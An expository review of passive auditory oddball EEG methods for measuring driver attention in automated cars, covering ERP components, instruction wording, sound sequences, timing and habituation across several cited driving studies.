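# Passive auditory oddball tests of driver attention in automated cars

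## Background: the brain's response to unexpected sounds, and the driver as supervisor

A passive auditory oddball test estimates how much attention a driver has to spare for sounds unrelated to driving. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, ran one on a former military landing strip near Stuttgart. Drivers sat at the wheel of a VW Golf that steered itself round a two-kilometre loop, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. They wore headphones and a cap with 32 electrodes, and heard a short beep every second or two. Most beeps had the same pitch, a few had a different one, and occasionally the drivers heard another kind of sound, such as a laugh, a helicopter or an animal. The researchers told them that the sounds were unimportant and that they could ignore them. But the drivers had to watch the car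 all the time and step in if it failed, and about seven minutes into the drive it began to drift slowly to the right.

It is hard to judge a supervising driver's attention from how the car moves, because the car usually holds its lane whether or not the driver is watching the road. Questionnaires are also limited because drivers may underestimate the mental work of passive supervision, as Stapel and others suggested in a 2019 study cited by Figalová and colleagues. The brain responds to unexpected sounds, such as a laugh or a helicopter, without the driver having to move or report anything. Researchers use the size of that response to estimate how much attention remains for events outside the current task.

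### What Level 2 and Level 3 leave to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but SAE still considers the human to be driving, even with both feet off the pedals. A handout from PAVE (2026), a US coalition that educates the public about automated vehicles, quotes SAE as saying that the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety agency, shortens this to "You drive, you monitor."

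At Level 3, the car drives itself while the system is on. The person in the driver's seat may turn to something else but has to take over when the car issues a take-over request, which may happen when the conditions the system needs no longer hold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, notes in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that the driver must also take over after a mechanical failure unrelated to the automation, and that the system may not issue a request in that case.

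SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the levels of driving automation by the role that the design expects of the driver, and a driver who neglects the road still has that role. A researcher who knows that a car is at Level 2 therefore knows what the driver should be attending to, but has to measure what the driver actually attends to.

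Hearing matters at both levels because drivers can hear sounds from every direction, wherever they are looking. They may hear a siren or a horn before its source comes into view. A Level 3 driver who is looking at a phone may first learn of a take-over request from a chime. Other sounds have no fixed meaning but may still deserve a moment's thought. *A potential for distraction* (Chuang, 2018) gives the examples of a child crying in the back seat and an odd squeak from the engine. *The novelty P3* (Friedman, Cycowicz and Gaeta, 2001), a review of the brain's responses to novelty, also uses driving as an example. A commuter who is deep in thought or absorbed in the radio can drive a familiar stretch of road without remembering it and barely notice the traffic noise, yet a horn or a screech of tyres still draws their attention. Psychologists call this involuntary turn towards something new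 or unexpected the orienting response, and the oddball test is meant to detect it in the brain's electrical activity.

### From EEG to event-related potential

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the small voltage differences between points on the scalp, which arise from the activity of large groups of brain cells. The response to any single sound is hard to see in an EEG because it is small compared with the brain's ongoing activity. Friedman and colleagues put such responses at between 1 and 30 microvolts (millionths of a volt).

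Researchers extract the brain's response to a given kind of sound by averaging. They cut out a short stretch of the recording around each presentation, align the stretches at the start of the sound, and take the mean at every time point. Activity that occurs at a fixed delay after the sound remains in the average, while unrelated activity tends to cancel because it is positive in some stretches and negative in others. If this background activity has a standard deviation of σ and varies independently from one stretch to the next, averaging N stretches reduces its standard deviation to σ/√N. A background of 20 microvolts falls to 4 after 25 sounds and to 2 after 100. The averaged curve is called the event-related potential (ERP). Its separate peaks and troughs are called components, and Friedman and colleagues consider 15 to 30 presentations enough for the larger ones.

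An ERP averages the brain's responses to a series of sounds, so a driver whose attention came and went over a quarter of an hour can produce the same ERP as one who was moderately attentive throughout.

In an oddball sequence, one sound is frequent and the others are rare. The version that researchers use with drivers has three kinds of sound: the standard, a frequent tone; the deviant, an infrequent tone of a different pitch; and the novel sounds, rare recordings from everyday life. In an active oddball task, the listener counts the deviants or presses a button for them. In a passive task, the listener ignores the sounds while doing something else. In the laboratory this has often been watching a silent film or reading a book, and in driver studies it is driving.

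Every sound evokes some response, so researchers usually subtract the ERP for the standard sound from the ERP for the rare one. The resulting difference wave shows the part of the brain's response that occurs because the sound was unusual.

### Three stages of distraction

Much of what psychologists know about that difference wave comes from experiments in which an irrelevant sound disturbs a simple task. Carles Escera's group in Barcelona asked people to classify digits on a screen as odd or even, and played a sound about 300 milliseconds (ms) before each digit. The sound was the same tone four times in five, and otherwise either a slightly higher or lower "deviant" tone or a novel sound such as a telephone, a drill or breaking glass. *Electrophysiological Indexes of the Detection and Processing of Auditory Distractors* (Corral, 2008), a doctoral thesis from that group, reports that novel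 sounds typically delayed the answer by about 25 ms. Deviant tones typically delayed it by only about 5 ms, but people then made noticeably more mistakes.

The difference wave in these experiments goes down, up and down again, a pattern Escera and Corral named the distraction potential. Most driving studies have adopted an account that assigns a stage of distraction to each swing. As Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang (2016) describe it in *Steering Demands Diminish the Early-P3, Late-P3 and RON Components*, the brain keeps a running model of the regularities in the soundscape, even while the person is busy. When a sound doesn't fit the model, the brain detects the mismatch, attention may then shift to the sound, and finally attention returns to the task.

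The first swing, roughly 100 to 200 ms after the sound, contains the mismatch negativity (MMN), a negative wave that arises largely in and around the auditory cortex. Two observations link it to the detection of change. A rare tone evokes no MMN at the start of a sequence, or when no standards come between the rare tones, so the tone has to break a pattern to produce one. The MMN also grows larger and comes sooner as the difference between deviant and standard increases. It appears even when people watch a silent film and ignore the sounds, which is why Friedman and colleagues regard it as close to automatic.

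A tone of a new pitch might evoke a strong response without any comparison with the standard, simply because it excites nerve cells that the standard has left rested. Escera, Corral and Yago addressed this possibility in 2002 by using tones that were shorter or softer than the standard and so were unlikely to excite rested cells. These tones still evoked an MMN and slowed people's responses to the digits. Responses to novel sounds, such as barks and laughter, are harder to interpret. Corral reports that these sounds also enlarge the N1, an earlier negative wave that the onset of any sound evokes, and that the N1 and MMN overlap. In a driving study that relies on novel sounds, the first swing is therefore a mixture of the two.

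**Orienting.** The second swing is the P3a, which some authors call the novelty P3. It is a positive wave over the front and centre of the scalp that peaks at around 300 ms. Friedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaeta and colleagues that separated it from the MMN. Listeners judged the loudness of tones in the right ear. A little over half a second before each of these, an irrelevant tone sounded in the left ear. This tone was at 700 Hz 90% of the time and otherwise at 650 or 500 Hz. Both changes evoked an MMN, but only the larger one, to 500 Hz, evoked a significant P3a.

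This shows that the brain can register a change without responding further, but it does not connect the P3a with attention. Better evidence for that connection comes from bodily reactions. When people orient to something, the skin of their hands briefly conducts electricity better and their heart slows. Lyytinen and colleagues found that the MMN was the same size whether or not a deviant set off these reactions, but the positive wave was larger when the skin reacted. Knight found that patients with damage to the rear of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, had lost much of both the skin reaction and the positive wave to novel sounds.

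Behavioural evidence supports this. In Berti, Roeber and Schröger (2004), *Bottom-Up Influences on Working Memory*, the smallest deviants differed from the standard by 1 per cent in pitch and slowed people down on only some trials. The MMN was similar on slowed and unslowed trials, but the P3a appeared only on the slowed ones.

Like the orienting response, the P3a wears off. Friedman and Simpson played 48 different environmental sounds, six in each of eight blocks, and the wave at the front of the head shrank from the first sound in a block to the sixth, even though no sound was repeated. In a later comparison, the decline was much faster in people who read a book and ignored the sounds than in people who listened for a target tone. This complicates testing in a car, because a driver's P3a will shrink over the session even if the demands of driving stay constant.

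The P3a does not always accompany distraction. Corral cites Rinne and colleagues, who found that drops in loudness slowed people's responses without evoking a P3a, and Munka and Berti, who recorded a P3a with no slowing. Corral therefore prefers to interpret the P3a as an evaluation of how novel the sound is in its context, together with a resetting of the brain's plans for action. *Involuntary Capture and Voluntary Reorienting of Attention Decline*, a study of ageing, mentions another proposal, that the P3a marks the release of attention from its current object before any switch. All of these interpretations place the P3a after the brain detects the sound and before attention returns to the task, and the driving studies need little more than this ordering. But they make it risky to infer from a P3a alone that a driver's performance suffered.

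Corral describes two phases in the P3a wave. The early phase, between about 220 and 320 ms, is strongest at the centre of the scalp and mostly unaffected by what the listener is attending to. The later phase, between 300 and 400 ms, is strongest at the right front and grows when the listener can monitor the sounds. The timing also varies with age. In *ERP Biomarkers of Auditory–Visual Distraction in Aging and Cognitive Impairment* (2025), the P3a came at 290 ms on average in the younger group and at 320 ms in healthy older people. Figalová and colleagues' drivers were between 22 and 64 years old, so a single time window will suit some of them better than others.

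The last swing is the reorienting negativity (RON), at about 500 to 600 ms. Schröger and Wolff, who described it in 1998, played people the same sounds under three sets of instructions. The RON appeared when the deviants disturbed a task. It was absent when the task was to pick out the deviants, so that people had no other task to return to, and when they ignored the sounds and worked on an unrelated visual task.

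Escera, Yago and Alho then varied the gap between the irrelevant sound and the digit, and found that the timing of the RON followed the task rather than the sound. The RON peaked about 345 ms after the digit whether the gap was 245 or 355 ms, which is about 590 or 700 ms after the sound.

Neither result applies directly to driving. A driver has no digit that marks the moment of return, so the timing can't be checked in the same way. Schröger and Wolff saw no RON when people ignored the sounds during a visual task, which is close to what a driver does in a passive test. However, Scheer and colleagues recorded a RON to ignored environmental sounds in a steering experiment. Perhaps a sound such as a human laugh pulls attention far enough from the task that it has to return, while a slightly odd tone does not.

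### P3a and P3b

A second positive wave, the P3b, occurs in much the same period as the P3a, and older papers often call both P300. The P3b is largest towards the back of the scalp and usually peaks somewhat later than the P3a. It typically appears when a rare event matters to the task or calls for a decision, as when a listener presses a button for the deviant tone. Sutton and coworkers discovered it in 1965, and for about ten years researchers thought it was the only wave of its kind. In 1975, Courchesne and colleagues inserted strange, hard-to-name patterns into a series of familiar digits or letters. Nobody had to respond to these patterns, but they evoked a wave further forward on the head than the targets did. Squires and colleagues found a similar frontal wave, at about 280 ms, in response to rare tones.

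Brain damage can also reduce one wave without the other. In Knight's patients with injuries to the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, the frontal wave to novel sounds was much smaller than in healthy people, but the wave to targets was not. Injuries near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes reduced both waves, so the two share some brain mechanisms.

Whether a sound evokes a P3a or a P3b depends largely on its role for the listener. Friedman and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment in which Gaeta used a dog bark and a bird call as the two sounds of an ordinary oddball task and told people beforehand which one to respond to. Neither sound produced the frontal pattern, and the response to the target was largest at the back of the head, as a P3b is. Conversely, in a study by Fabiani and Friedman, plain target tones evoked a frontal, novelty-like response during the practice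 block, when the situation was still unfamiliar, and the frontal part faded as people got used to the task. Both waves can also occur in response to the same sound, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the rear part of the response to novel sounds is a true P3b. Researchers in the driving studies therefore look for the P3a at the front of the head and are careful about what they tell drivers about the sounds.

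Researchers usually assume that driving draws on a limited supply of attention, so they interpret a smaller P3a as a sign that less attention was left for the sound. Figalová and colleagues argue that this does not always hold, because a driver under little load may also choose to ignore the sounds.

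## Whether drivers should ignore the sounds or respond to them

A driver with little to do may listen to the sounds or ignore them, depending partly on the researcher's instructions. Using an active test, in which the driver responds to the deviant tone, rather than a passive one therefore affects both the driver's state during the test and the brain response researchers can measure.

### What a tone task adds and what it costs

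The argument for having drivers respond to tones is that driving performance alone may not show how much attention they have left. Scheer's doctoral thesis, *Auditory distraction during visuomotor steering* (2017), describes how people doing an easy task have attention to spare and can absorb extra demand without doing worse. Performance drops only when the demand exceeds the attention they have. Lane keeping can therefore look the same in two conditions that leave very different amounts of attention unused. Responding to tones draws on that unused attention, so if drivers respond more slowly or miss more tones in one condition, that condition probably left them less attention.

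Button presses also show that the driver was awake, heard the tone and could tell it from the standard. A passive test collects no responses to the sounds, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a small P3a came from a driver who was absorbed in the road, successfully ignoring the sounds or nearly asleep.

The main objection to having drivers respond to the tones is that the task may disturb their driving. Chuang argues in *A potential for distraction* that telling sounds apart could interact with steering and change the demands that the researcher wants to measure. Scheer cites a 1977 finding by McLeod that two tasks interfere more when both need the hands than when one needs the hands and the other the voice, which suggests that pressing a button would interfere with steering more than answering aloud. Silent counting leaves the hands free, but it produces only a total at the end,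 so the researcher can't tell which tones the driver missed. In an automated car, a tone task could also give a bored supervisor something to do, making the drive less monotonous than the one the researcher wants to study.

Drivers who respond to the tones can also choose how to divide their effort between the tones and the road. If one driver favours the road and another favours the tones, their brain responses will differ even though driving is equally demanding for both. Even if drivers divide their effort consistently, the result reflects the demands of driving, of the tone task and of combining the two, and there is no simple way to separate them.

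### From counted tones to ignored ones

Early experiments, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, used active tasks in which people counted rare tones or pressed a button for them while using a control stick to keep a moving object on target. Isreal and colleagues (1980), in *P300 and Tracking Difficulty*, found that the P300 to counted tones was smaller when people also had to track the object. Making the object change direction more often made the task harder but did not reduce the P300 further.

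Kramer, Wickens and colleagues (1981), in *Primary and Secondary Task Analysis of Step Tracking*, made the task harder in another way, which did reduce the P300 to tones. They compared first-order control, in which the position of the stick sets the object's speed, with second-order control, in which it sets the acceleration and the person has to anticipate how fast the object will soon be moving. While tracking, people counted tones, flashes or the target's jumps. The P300 to flashes was smaller once tracking began, but the harder control made no further difference to it. The P300 to the target's jumps grew with difficulty, even when nobody was counting them.

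Wickens, Kramer and colleagues (1983), in *Performance of Concurrent Tasks*, described a trade-off in which the response to cursor jumps grew and the response to the secondary task's tones shrank as tracking became more demanding. Sirevaag, Kramer and colleagues (1989), in *Resource Reciprocity*, found that the gains for the tracking task complemented the losses for the secondary task. This would be expected if both tasks drew on the same limited supply of attention.

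People had to respond to the tones in these experiments, so the P300 was mainly a P3b, and the results may not extend to a bark or a laugh that needs no response. Chuang cites the 1983 experiment for a stronger claim, that steering demands reduce the response to pure tones only if people have to discriminate between them. Wickens and colleagues' own summary covers only the secondary-task tones. But an experiment in Scheer's thesis supports the claim. Ignored pure tones evoked similar responses whether people were steering or just watching, while the P3a to ignored environmental sounds was smaller during steering.

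Kramer, Trejo and Humphrey (1995), in *Assessment of Mental Workload with Task-Irrelevant Auditory Probes*, tried using tones that required no response. They told ten trained US Navy radar operators to ignore background tones while watching a simulated display on which the number and type of targets varied. The early negative waves, including the MMN, became smaller when the radar task began and smaller again when it became harder. The P300 also became smaller when the task began, but did not shrink further when it became harder.

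That fall in the P300 is hard to interpret. In the baseline block, before the radar task, the operators had to respond to one of two rare tones. When the radar task began, they took on demanding visual work and no longer had to respond to the tones, and either change could have reduced the P300. The P300 did not change between easy and hard radar work, and this comparison is easier to interpret because the operators ignored the tones in both.

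Using ignored tones also assumes that people give their spare attention to the tones, but an operator with plenty to spare may think about something else. To address this problem, Ullsperger and colleagues (2001), in *Auditory probe sensitivity to mental workload changes*, added novel sounds that attract attention whether or not the listener wants to give it. Fifteen volunteers monitored gauges, did mental arithmetic, or did both at once, while they heard a sequence of 80% standard tones at 1000 Hz, 10% deviant tones at 2000 Hz and 10% novel sounds. Doing both tasks together clearly impaired performance, and the researchers concluded that the N1 and the P3 were sensitive to the workload. They suggested that novel sounds might overcome the problem of uncommitted spare attention. Novel sounds are harder to ignore, but a person can still be more or less inclined to listen to them.

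Researchers now use essentially this three-sound sequence with drivers. The tracking experiments measured the P3b response to tones that participants counted, while the passive test measures the P3a response to novel sounds that drivers ignore, so the experiments support the passive test only indirectly.

### One experiment with both instructions

*Event-related potentials and secondary task performance during simulated driving* (Wester, Böcker and colleagues, 2008) describes a driving experiment that used both kinds of instruction. The participants were 20 healthy people from the university population in Utrecht, 18 of them women, with an average age of 23. They sat in a dimly lit room and used a steering wheel to keep a vehicle in the centre of a winding road on a computer screen. There was no other traffic, and they never had to brake, overtake or stop at a light.

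The sounds came through earphones, with 2.2 seconds of silence between them. Each five-minute block contained 104 standard tones at 1000 Hz, 13 deviant tones at 1100 Hz and 13 environmental sounds, such as sneezes, barks and running water. Ten participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they heard the deviant tone. The researchers told the other ten to ignore the sounds. Everyone completed four blocks with sounds alone, four with driving alone and four with both, so each person heard 52 environmental sounds while driving and 52 while not driving.

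Wester and colleagues measured the P3a as the average difference between responses to novel and standard sounds from 325 to 375 ms, at an electrode near the front and centre of the head. The P3a was significantly smaller during driving in the passive group (F(1,9) = 32.12, p < .001). It was also smaller in the active group, but not significantly (F(1,9) = 3.66). An F value compares the average change with how much that change varies between people, and with ten people per group it must exceed about 5.1 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

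Most of the other measures did not change significantly:

| Measure | Passive group | Active group |
|---|---|---|
| P3a, with driving against without | Smaller, F = 32.12 | Not significant, F = 3.66 |
| MMN, with driving against without | Not significant, F < 1 | Not tested |
| RON, with driving against without | Not significant, F < 1 | Not significant, F = 3.60 |
| P3b to the deviant tone, with driving against without | Not tested | Not significant, F = 2.96 |
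| Steering error, with sounds against without | Not significant, F < 1 | Not significant, F = 1.21 |

Drivers who had to respond to tones steered about as well as they did in silence, which is some evidence that a tone task does not compete with driving. Wester and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may use separate mental channels, or that the tone task may have been too easy to interfere. The driving was also easy and only ten people took part, so the result does not rule out interference in traffic.

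Button presses showed that reaction times varied more from tone to tone during driving, with a standard deviation of 105 ms against 88 ms without driving. Average reaction time did not differ significantly (597 ms with driving and 542 ms without), and people missed fewer than 1% of the deviant tones in either condition. Wester and colleagues interpret the greater variation as occasional lapses of attention to the tones, perhaps in difficult stretches such as curves, followed by moments of extra alertness. A passive test would have missed this variation because it has no button presses, and averaging the brain responses would hide it.

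Wester and colleagues found that driving significantly reduced the P3a in people who ignored the sounds (the passive group) but not in people who responded to them (the active group). They analysed the groups separately and did not test whether the reduction was larger in one than in the other, so these results do not establish that driving reduces the P3a only when people ignore the sounds. If the reduction varied from person to person by the same amount in both groups, the two F values would imply that it was larger in the passive group (t = 2.65 with 18 degrees of freedom, p of about .02). But the active group could easily have varied more, because some drivers may take the tone task more seriously than others, and the calculation would then be invalid.

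Another weakness of the comparison with the sounds-only blocks is that passive participants in those blocks had no film to watch and no road to follow, and it is hard to ignore barks and sneezes in a dim room with nothing else to do. Debener, Makeig and colleagues (2005), in *What is novel in the novelty oddball paradigm?*, cite an experiment by Holdstock and Rugg in which novel sounds evoked a larger response from people who simply listened than from people who ignored them while playing a computer game. Some of the fall in Wester and colleagues' passive group may therefore be due to having any task at all, rather than to steering in particular.

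### Making one tone matter

Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang (2019) point out that a tone task could either weaken or strengthen the response to novel sounds, such as a bark. It might use up attention for hearing and leave less for these sounds, or it might direct more attention to everything the person hears.

Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang published an experiment on this question in 2018, which is also a chapter of Scheer's thesis. Forty-eight people used a joystick to keep a tilting line level while they heard tones at 300 and 700 Hz, one frequent and the other rare, and environmental sounds such as human laughter. The researchers told half of them to press a key with the left hand for the rare tone and ignore the environmental sounds, and told the other half to ignore all the sounds. In a third of the trials, participants watched a recording of the experimenter doing the steering task instead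 of doing it themselves.

The environmental sounds evoked a larger response in the group that was listening for the rare tone. This difference occurred only from 395 to 492 ms, during the late phase of the P3a. Earlier waves, including the early P3a, were about the same in both groups. Steering reduced the late P3a by a similar amount in both groups. The researchers tested for an interaction between steering and instruction at every electrode and time point from 100 to 700 ms and found none.

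With 24 people in each group rather than ten, this direct test found no sign that a tone task prevents steering from reducing the P3a. That counts against reading Wester and colleagues' results as evidence of such an effect. The tasks differed, since steadying a line is not lane keeping, and the comparison was with watching rather than with no task. Still, the simplest account of both experiments is that the instruction raises or lowers the late response and the steering task reduces it from that level. Researchers who give the same instruction throughout can then still compare driving conditions, but comparing the size of the P3a between an active study and a passive one is much less reliable.

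The additional task seems to have placed little burden on the participants. The groups did not differ in how well they steadied the line or how demanding they rated the work on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. For both measures, the data were about three and a half times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed. However, the tone task was easy. The researchers had designed it to require listening without straining anyone, and people could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

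The larger late P3a does not necessarily mean that the laugh captured more attention, because at about 400 ms the P3a overlaps with the P3b. Chuang considers the late phase comparable to the P300 that counted tones evoke. Debener and colleagues show how such an overlap can mislead. They had 16 people count rare tones and 17 count environmental sounds. At the top of the head, the response to the environmental sounds peaked at nearly 18 microvolts in those who counted them and at about 12 in those who did not. The researchers used independent component analysis, which separates a recording from many electrodes into sources that vary independently. The frontal source, which resembled the P3a, was about the same size in both groups. A source further back, which resembled the P3b, also contributed to the response and probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

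Measuring only the early P3a would make the result depend less on the instruction, but researchers may then miss some of the demands of driving. Chuang reports that more complex steering dynamics reduced only the late phase.

### What "passive" does to the driver

A passive test can influence how drivers process sounds. In the 2018 experiment, people who disregarded all sounds had less reason to listen, and their late response to a laugh was smaller than that of people who were listening for something else. A driver on an ordinary road is somewhere between these two states, with no tones to respond to but with horns and sirens that may matter at any moment. A passive test can therefore underestimate how much drivers normally process unexpected sounds, and an active test can overestimate it.

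In the 2018 publication, Scheer considered the smaller response relevant to inattentional deafness, the failure to notice a clearly audible sound, and suggested giving pilots simple, frequent listening tasks to keep them aware of what they hear. If such tasks do keep people aware, using one in a driving study would distort the measurement of how aware drivers are without it.

For most studies of automated driving, it is better to tell drivers to ignore the sounds. These studies usually measure how much attention a driver has left under different kinds of automation, and having to respond to the sounds would change the result most when the driver has least to do. An active group, which does respond, is worth adding when the researcher also needs to know that drivers could hear the sounds. Van der Heiden and colleagues ran both an active and a passive group in their 2018 study of automated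 driving.

Passive instructions vary in their wording. Figalová and colleagues told drivers that the sounds were unimportant and that they could ignore them. Wester and colleagues told participants not to pay attention to them. Participants in the 2018 experiment were told to disregard all auditory information. None of these studies compared one wording with another, but a command to ignore the sounds may make ignoring them a small task in itself, and some drivers will try harder at it than others. Telling drivers that they can ignore the sounds is milder. A researcher could tell drivers that they will hear some sounds through the headphones, that the sounds have nothing to do with the car or the road, that they don't need to respond to them, and that they should drive or supervise as they otherwise would.

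An instruction to ignore sounds should cover only the test sounds. A driver who ignores everything audible may miss a horn, and at Level 3 perhaps the take-over request. If the automated car uses a chime for that request and the manually driven car has no chime, hearing matters more in the automated condition, and the 2018 result suggests that the late P3a could be larger there for that reason alone. Using the same audible alerts in both conditions, and describing them to drivers in the same words, would reduce this problem.

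Drivers need the same instruction in the baseline as in the drives. The instructions differed in the radar experiment, which made its comparison flawed. The baseline also needs something for drivers to look at, such as a recording of the road, so that the sounds aren't the only thing to attend to. Questions about what drivers heard are best asked after the last drive, because drivers who expect to be asked again have a reason to listen.

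## Choosing the sounds, their proportions and their timing

The sounds in a passive test must be intrusive enough to evoke a P3a in people who are free to ignore them, but not so alarming that drivers brake or look round for the source. The rare sounds must also occur often enough to give a clear average, although each repetition makes them less surprising. Most design choices for a sequence are compromises between these aims.

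### What each sound is for

The standard tone gives the brain a regularity to learn and serves as the baseline for the difference wave.

A novel sound such as a laugh is rarer than the standard, contains many frequencies instead of one, and means something to the listener. It also differs from the previous novel sound, which may have been a helicopter. If a sequence contained only standards and novel sounds, researchers couldn't tell whether the laugh evoked a P3a because of what it was or merely because it was rare.

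The deviant tone helps to separate these explanations. It usually occurs as often as all the novel sounds together, but it is as plain as the standard and has no meaning. The response to the deviant therefore shows the effect of rarity and a change of pitch. Any additional response to the novel sounds must come from their complexity, meaning or variety.

Scheer and colleagues made this comparison in their steering experiment. Both kinds of rare sound evoked an MMN, a P3a and a RON, but the P3a and RON were larger for the environmental sounds. Only the responses to environmental sounds shrank during steering. The researchers suggest that personal meaning and contrast with the surroundings could explain the larger responses. Roye and colleagues found that people respond more strongly to their own ringtone than to someone else's. Hughes and colleagues found that a female voice disturbed a visual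 memory task more among male voices than among other female voices.

A bark among beeps is meaningful and also contrasts with the other sounds, and comparing it with the deviant tone can't show which matters more. Adding a scrambled bark, with the same mixture of frequencies but no recognisable source, would help to separate the two effects.

The difference in pitch between the two tones also matters. In the experiment by Gaeta and colleagues, a change of 7% was too small to evoke a significant P3a. Researchers at Utrecht use tones only 10% apart, at 1000 and 1100 Hz. The groups at Tübingen and Ulm use 300 and 700 Hz, which are more than an octave apart. The wide gap provides a better control for the novel sounds, because it shows the size of the P3a that a conspicuous but meaningless change can evoke. The narrow gap suits an active group, because it makes them listen with some care.

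The control only helps if researchers report the responses to it. Figalová and colleagues played 90 deviants in each drive but did not publish the responses to them, so readers can't tell from their results whether the differences between drives were specific to environmental sounds.

### Two recipes and their timing

van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, used the Utrecht recipe in a driving simulator. It closely follows the one that Wester and colleagues had used there ten years earlier. Scheer and colleagues used the other recipe at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, and Figalová's group at Ulm University took the same set of environmental sounds to the test track. The Ulm group also made the rare sounds more frequent.

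| | van der Heiden and colleagues, Utrecht | Scheer and colleagues, Tübingen | Figalová and colleagues, Ulm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones | 1000 Hz standard, 1100 Hz deviant | 300 and 700 Hz, roles swapped between participants | 300 and 700 Hz, roles swapped between participants |
| Standard / deviant / novel | 80 / 10 / 10% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 71.4 / 14.3 / 14.3% |
| Different environmental sounds | 100 | 30 | 30 |
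| Length of each sound | Tones 400 ms, others 159 to 399 ms | 336 ms on average | 336 ms |
| Interval | 2.34 s from onset to onset | 1.20 s on average | 1.3 to 1.7 s |
| Sounds per block | 130 in about 5 min | Not stated (trials of 4 min 26 s) | 210 in about 5 min 30 s |
| Novel sounds per condition | 52 | Not stated | 90 |
| Level | 75 dB, earphones | 60 dB, headphones | 75 dB, headphones |

A novel sound comes about every 23 seconds in the Utrecht sequence and every 11 seconds in the Ulm one, so the Ulm sequence gives a cleaner average in less time. If the background activity has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, averaging reduces it to about 2.1 microvolts after 90 novel sounds from the Ulm sequence and 2.8 after 52 from the Utrecht one. A single Ulm block also contains 30 novel sounds, enough to average separately, while a Utrecht block contains only 13.

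The disadvantage is that rare sounds are more frequent at Ulm, with an average of two and a half standards for each one, compared with four at Utrecht. The brain therefore has less of a pattern to learn, and the interruptions are more expected. Each novel sound may evoke a smaller response as a result, which would offset some of the gain from having more of them.

Published intervals need checking, because "inter-stimulus interval" can mean either the silence between two sounds or the time from the start of one to the start of the next. Figalová and colleagues give an interval of 1300 to 1700 ms, which averages 1.5 seconds. If this were silence, each sound would add 0.336 seconds, and 210 sounds would take 6 minutes 26 seconds. If it were the time from start to start, they would take 5 minutes 15 seconds. The researchers report blocks of about 5 minutes 30 seconds, or one sound every 1.57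 seconds, so the interval must run from start to start. Rounding or small playback delays could account for the 15-second difference. Three such blocks with two 20-second pauses last 17 minutes 10 seconds, which matches the reported drive length of about 17 minutes.

The same check shows a discrepancy in the older Utrecht study. Wester and colleagues report 338 ms tones separated by 2.2 seconds of silence, which would make a block of 130 sounds last five and a half minutes. They describe the blocks as five minutes long, so the silence was probably closer to two seconds.

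The interval must also leave time for the response to finish. Figalová and colleagues analysed the 800 ms after each sound, using the 200 ms before it as a baseline. The next sound came at least 1300 ms later, so its baseline began after the previous sound's analysis period had ended. They also varied the interval at random, which keeps drivers from anticipating exactly when the next sound will come.

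A researcher could build an Ulm-style block as follows:

1. Choose 30 environmental sounds that people recognise easily, and cut them to about a third of a second. Fade each sound in and out over 10 ms so that it doesn't click.
2. Assign one tone as the standard and the other as the deviant, and swap them for half of the drivers. Otherwise, any difference between the responses to the two tones could be due to their pitch rather than their rarity.
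3. Take 150 standards, 30 deviants and the 30 environmental sounds. Attach a standard to the front of each rare sound, which gives 60 pairs and leaves 90 single standards.
4. Shuffle these 150 items. No rare sound can now come first or directly follow another. If the block ends with a rare sound, shuffle again.
5. Draw each onset-to-onset interval at random from between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds.
6. Shuffle again for every block, so that drivers can't learn the order.

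### Habituation and repeated sounds

The orienting response weakens as a sound becomes familiar, a process called habituation. Friedman and colleagues describe Sokolov's explanation, in which the brain forms a model of the sound and compares what it hears with that model. The response fades as the model comes to match the sound.

Debener, Kranczioch and colleagues (2002), in *Auditory novelty oddball allows reliable distinction of top–down and bottom–up processes*, tested whether this decline lasts. They played 72 environmental sounds once each to 14 people who were counting rare tones. The response to these sounds fell from 5.1 microvolts in the first half of the session to 4.6 in the second. When the same people heard the same sounds a week later, the response had recovered, but it declined again during the session.

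Repeating a sound also reduces the response, at least if people can identify it. Cycowicz and Friedman played environmental sounds twice to 16 volunteers and afterwards asked them to identify each one. For sounds they identified correctly, the frontal part of the response was smaller the second time. For the other sounds, the frontal part hardly changed, while the part towards the back of the head grew. This is a problem for driver studies because the laughs and barks that attract attention best are also easy to identify.

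In the Ulm study, drivers heard each of the 30 environmental sounds once per block, or three times in each of the three drives. By the start of the last drive they had already heard every "novel" sound six times, so the sounds were still rare and very different from a beep, but no longer new. The 2018 Utrecht study repeated its sounds much less. Its 12 blocks contained 156 environmental sounds drawn from a set of 100, so each one occurred about 1.6 times on average.

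Figalová and colleagues varied the order of the three drives between participants, which spreads the effect of habituation evenly over the conditions. This works well if the response fades at the same rate in every kind of drive. But attention may affect that rate, and a relaxed Level 3 driver may listen to the sounds more or less closely than one who is steering. Different rates of habituation could then account for part of a difference in response between manual and automated driving. Separate averages for the first, second and third block of each drive would help to show whether this happened.

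Age could complicate the comparison further. *Effects of aging on the novelty P3* (Friedman, Kazmerski and Cycowicz, 1998) compared young adults with people of about 70. In the young adults, the response declined over the session, mostly at the front of the head when they attended to the sounds and across the whole head when they ignored them. The older people showed no reliable decline in either case. In a sample of drivers with a wide range of ages, the P3a may therefore fade quickly in some and barely at all in others.

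Researchers can reduce the problem by alternating the conditions in short blocks. Van der Heiden and colleagues had participants look at a still picture of the road, watch a recorded drive and drive themselves in turn, for about five minutes each, and repeated this cycle four times. Every condition was therefore tested both early and late in the session. Alternating conditions this way is easy in a simulator, and probably feasible on a test track if the driver can switch the automation on and off.

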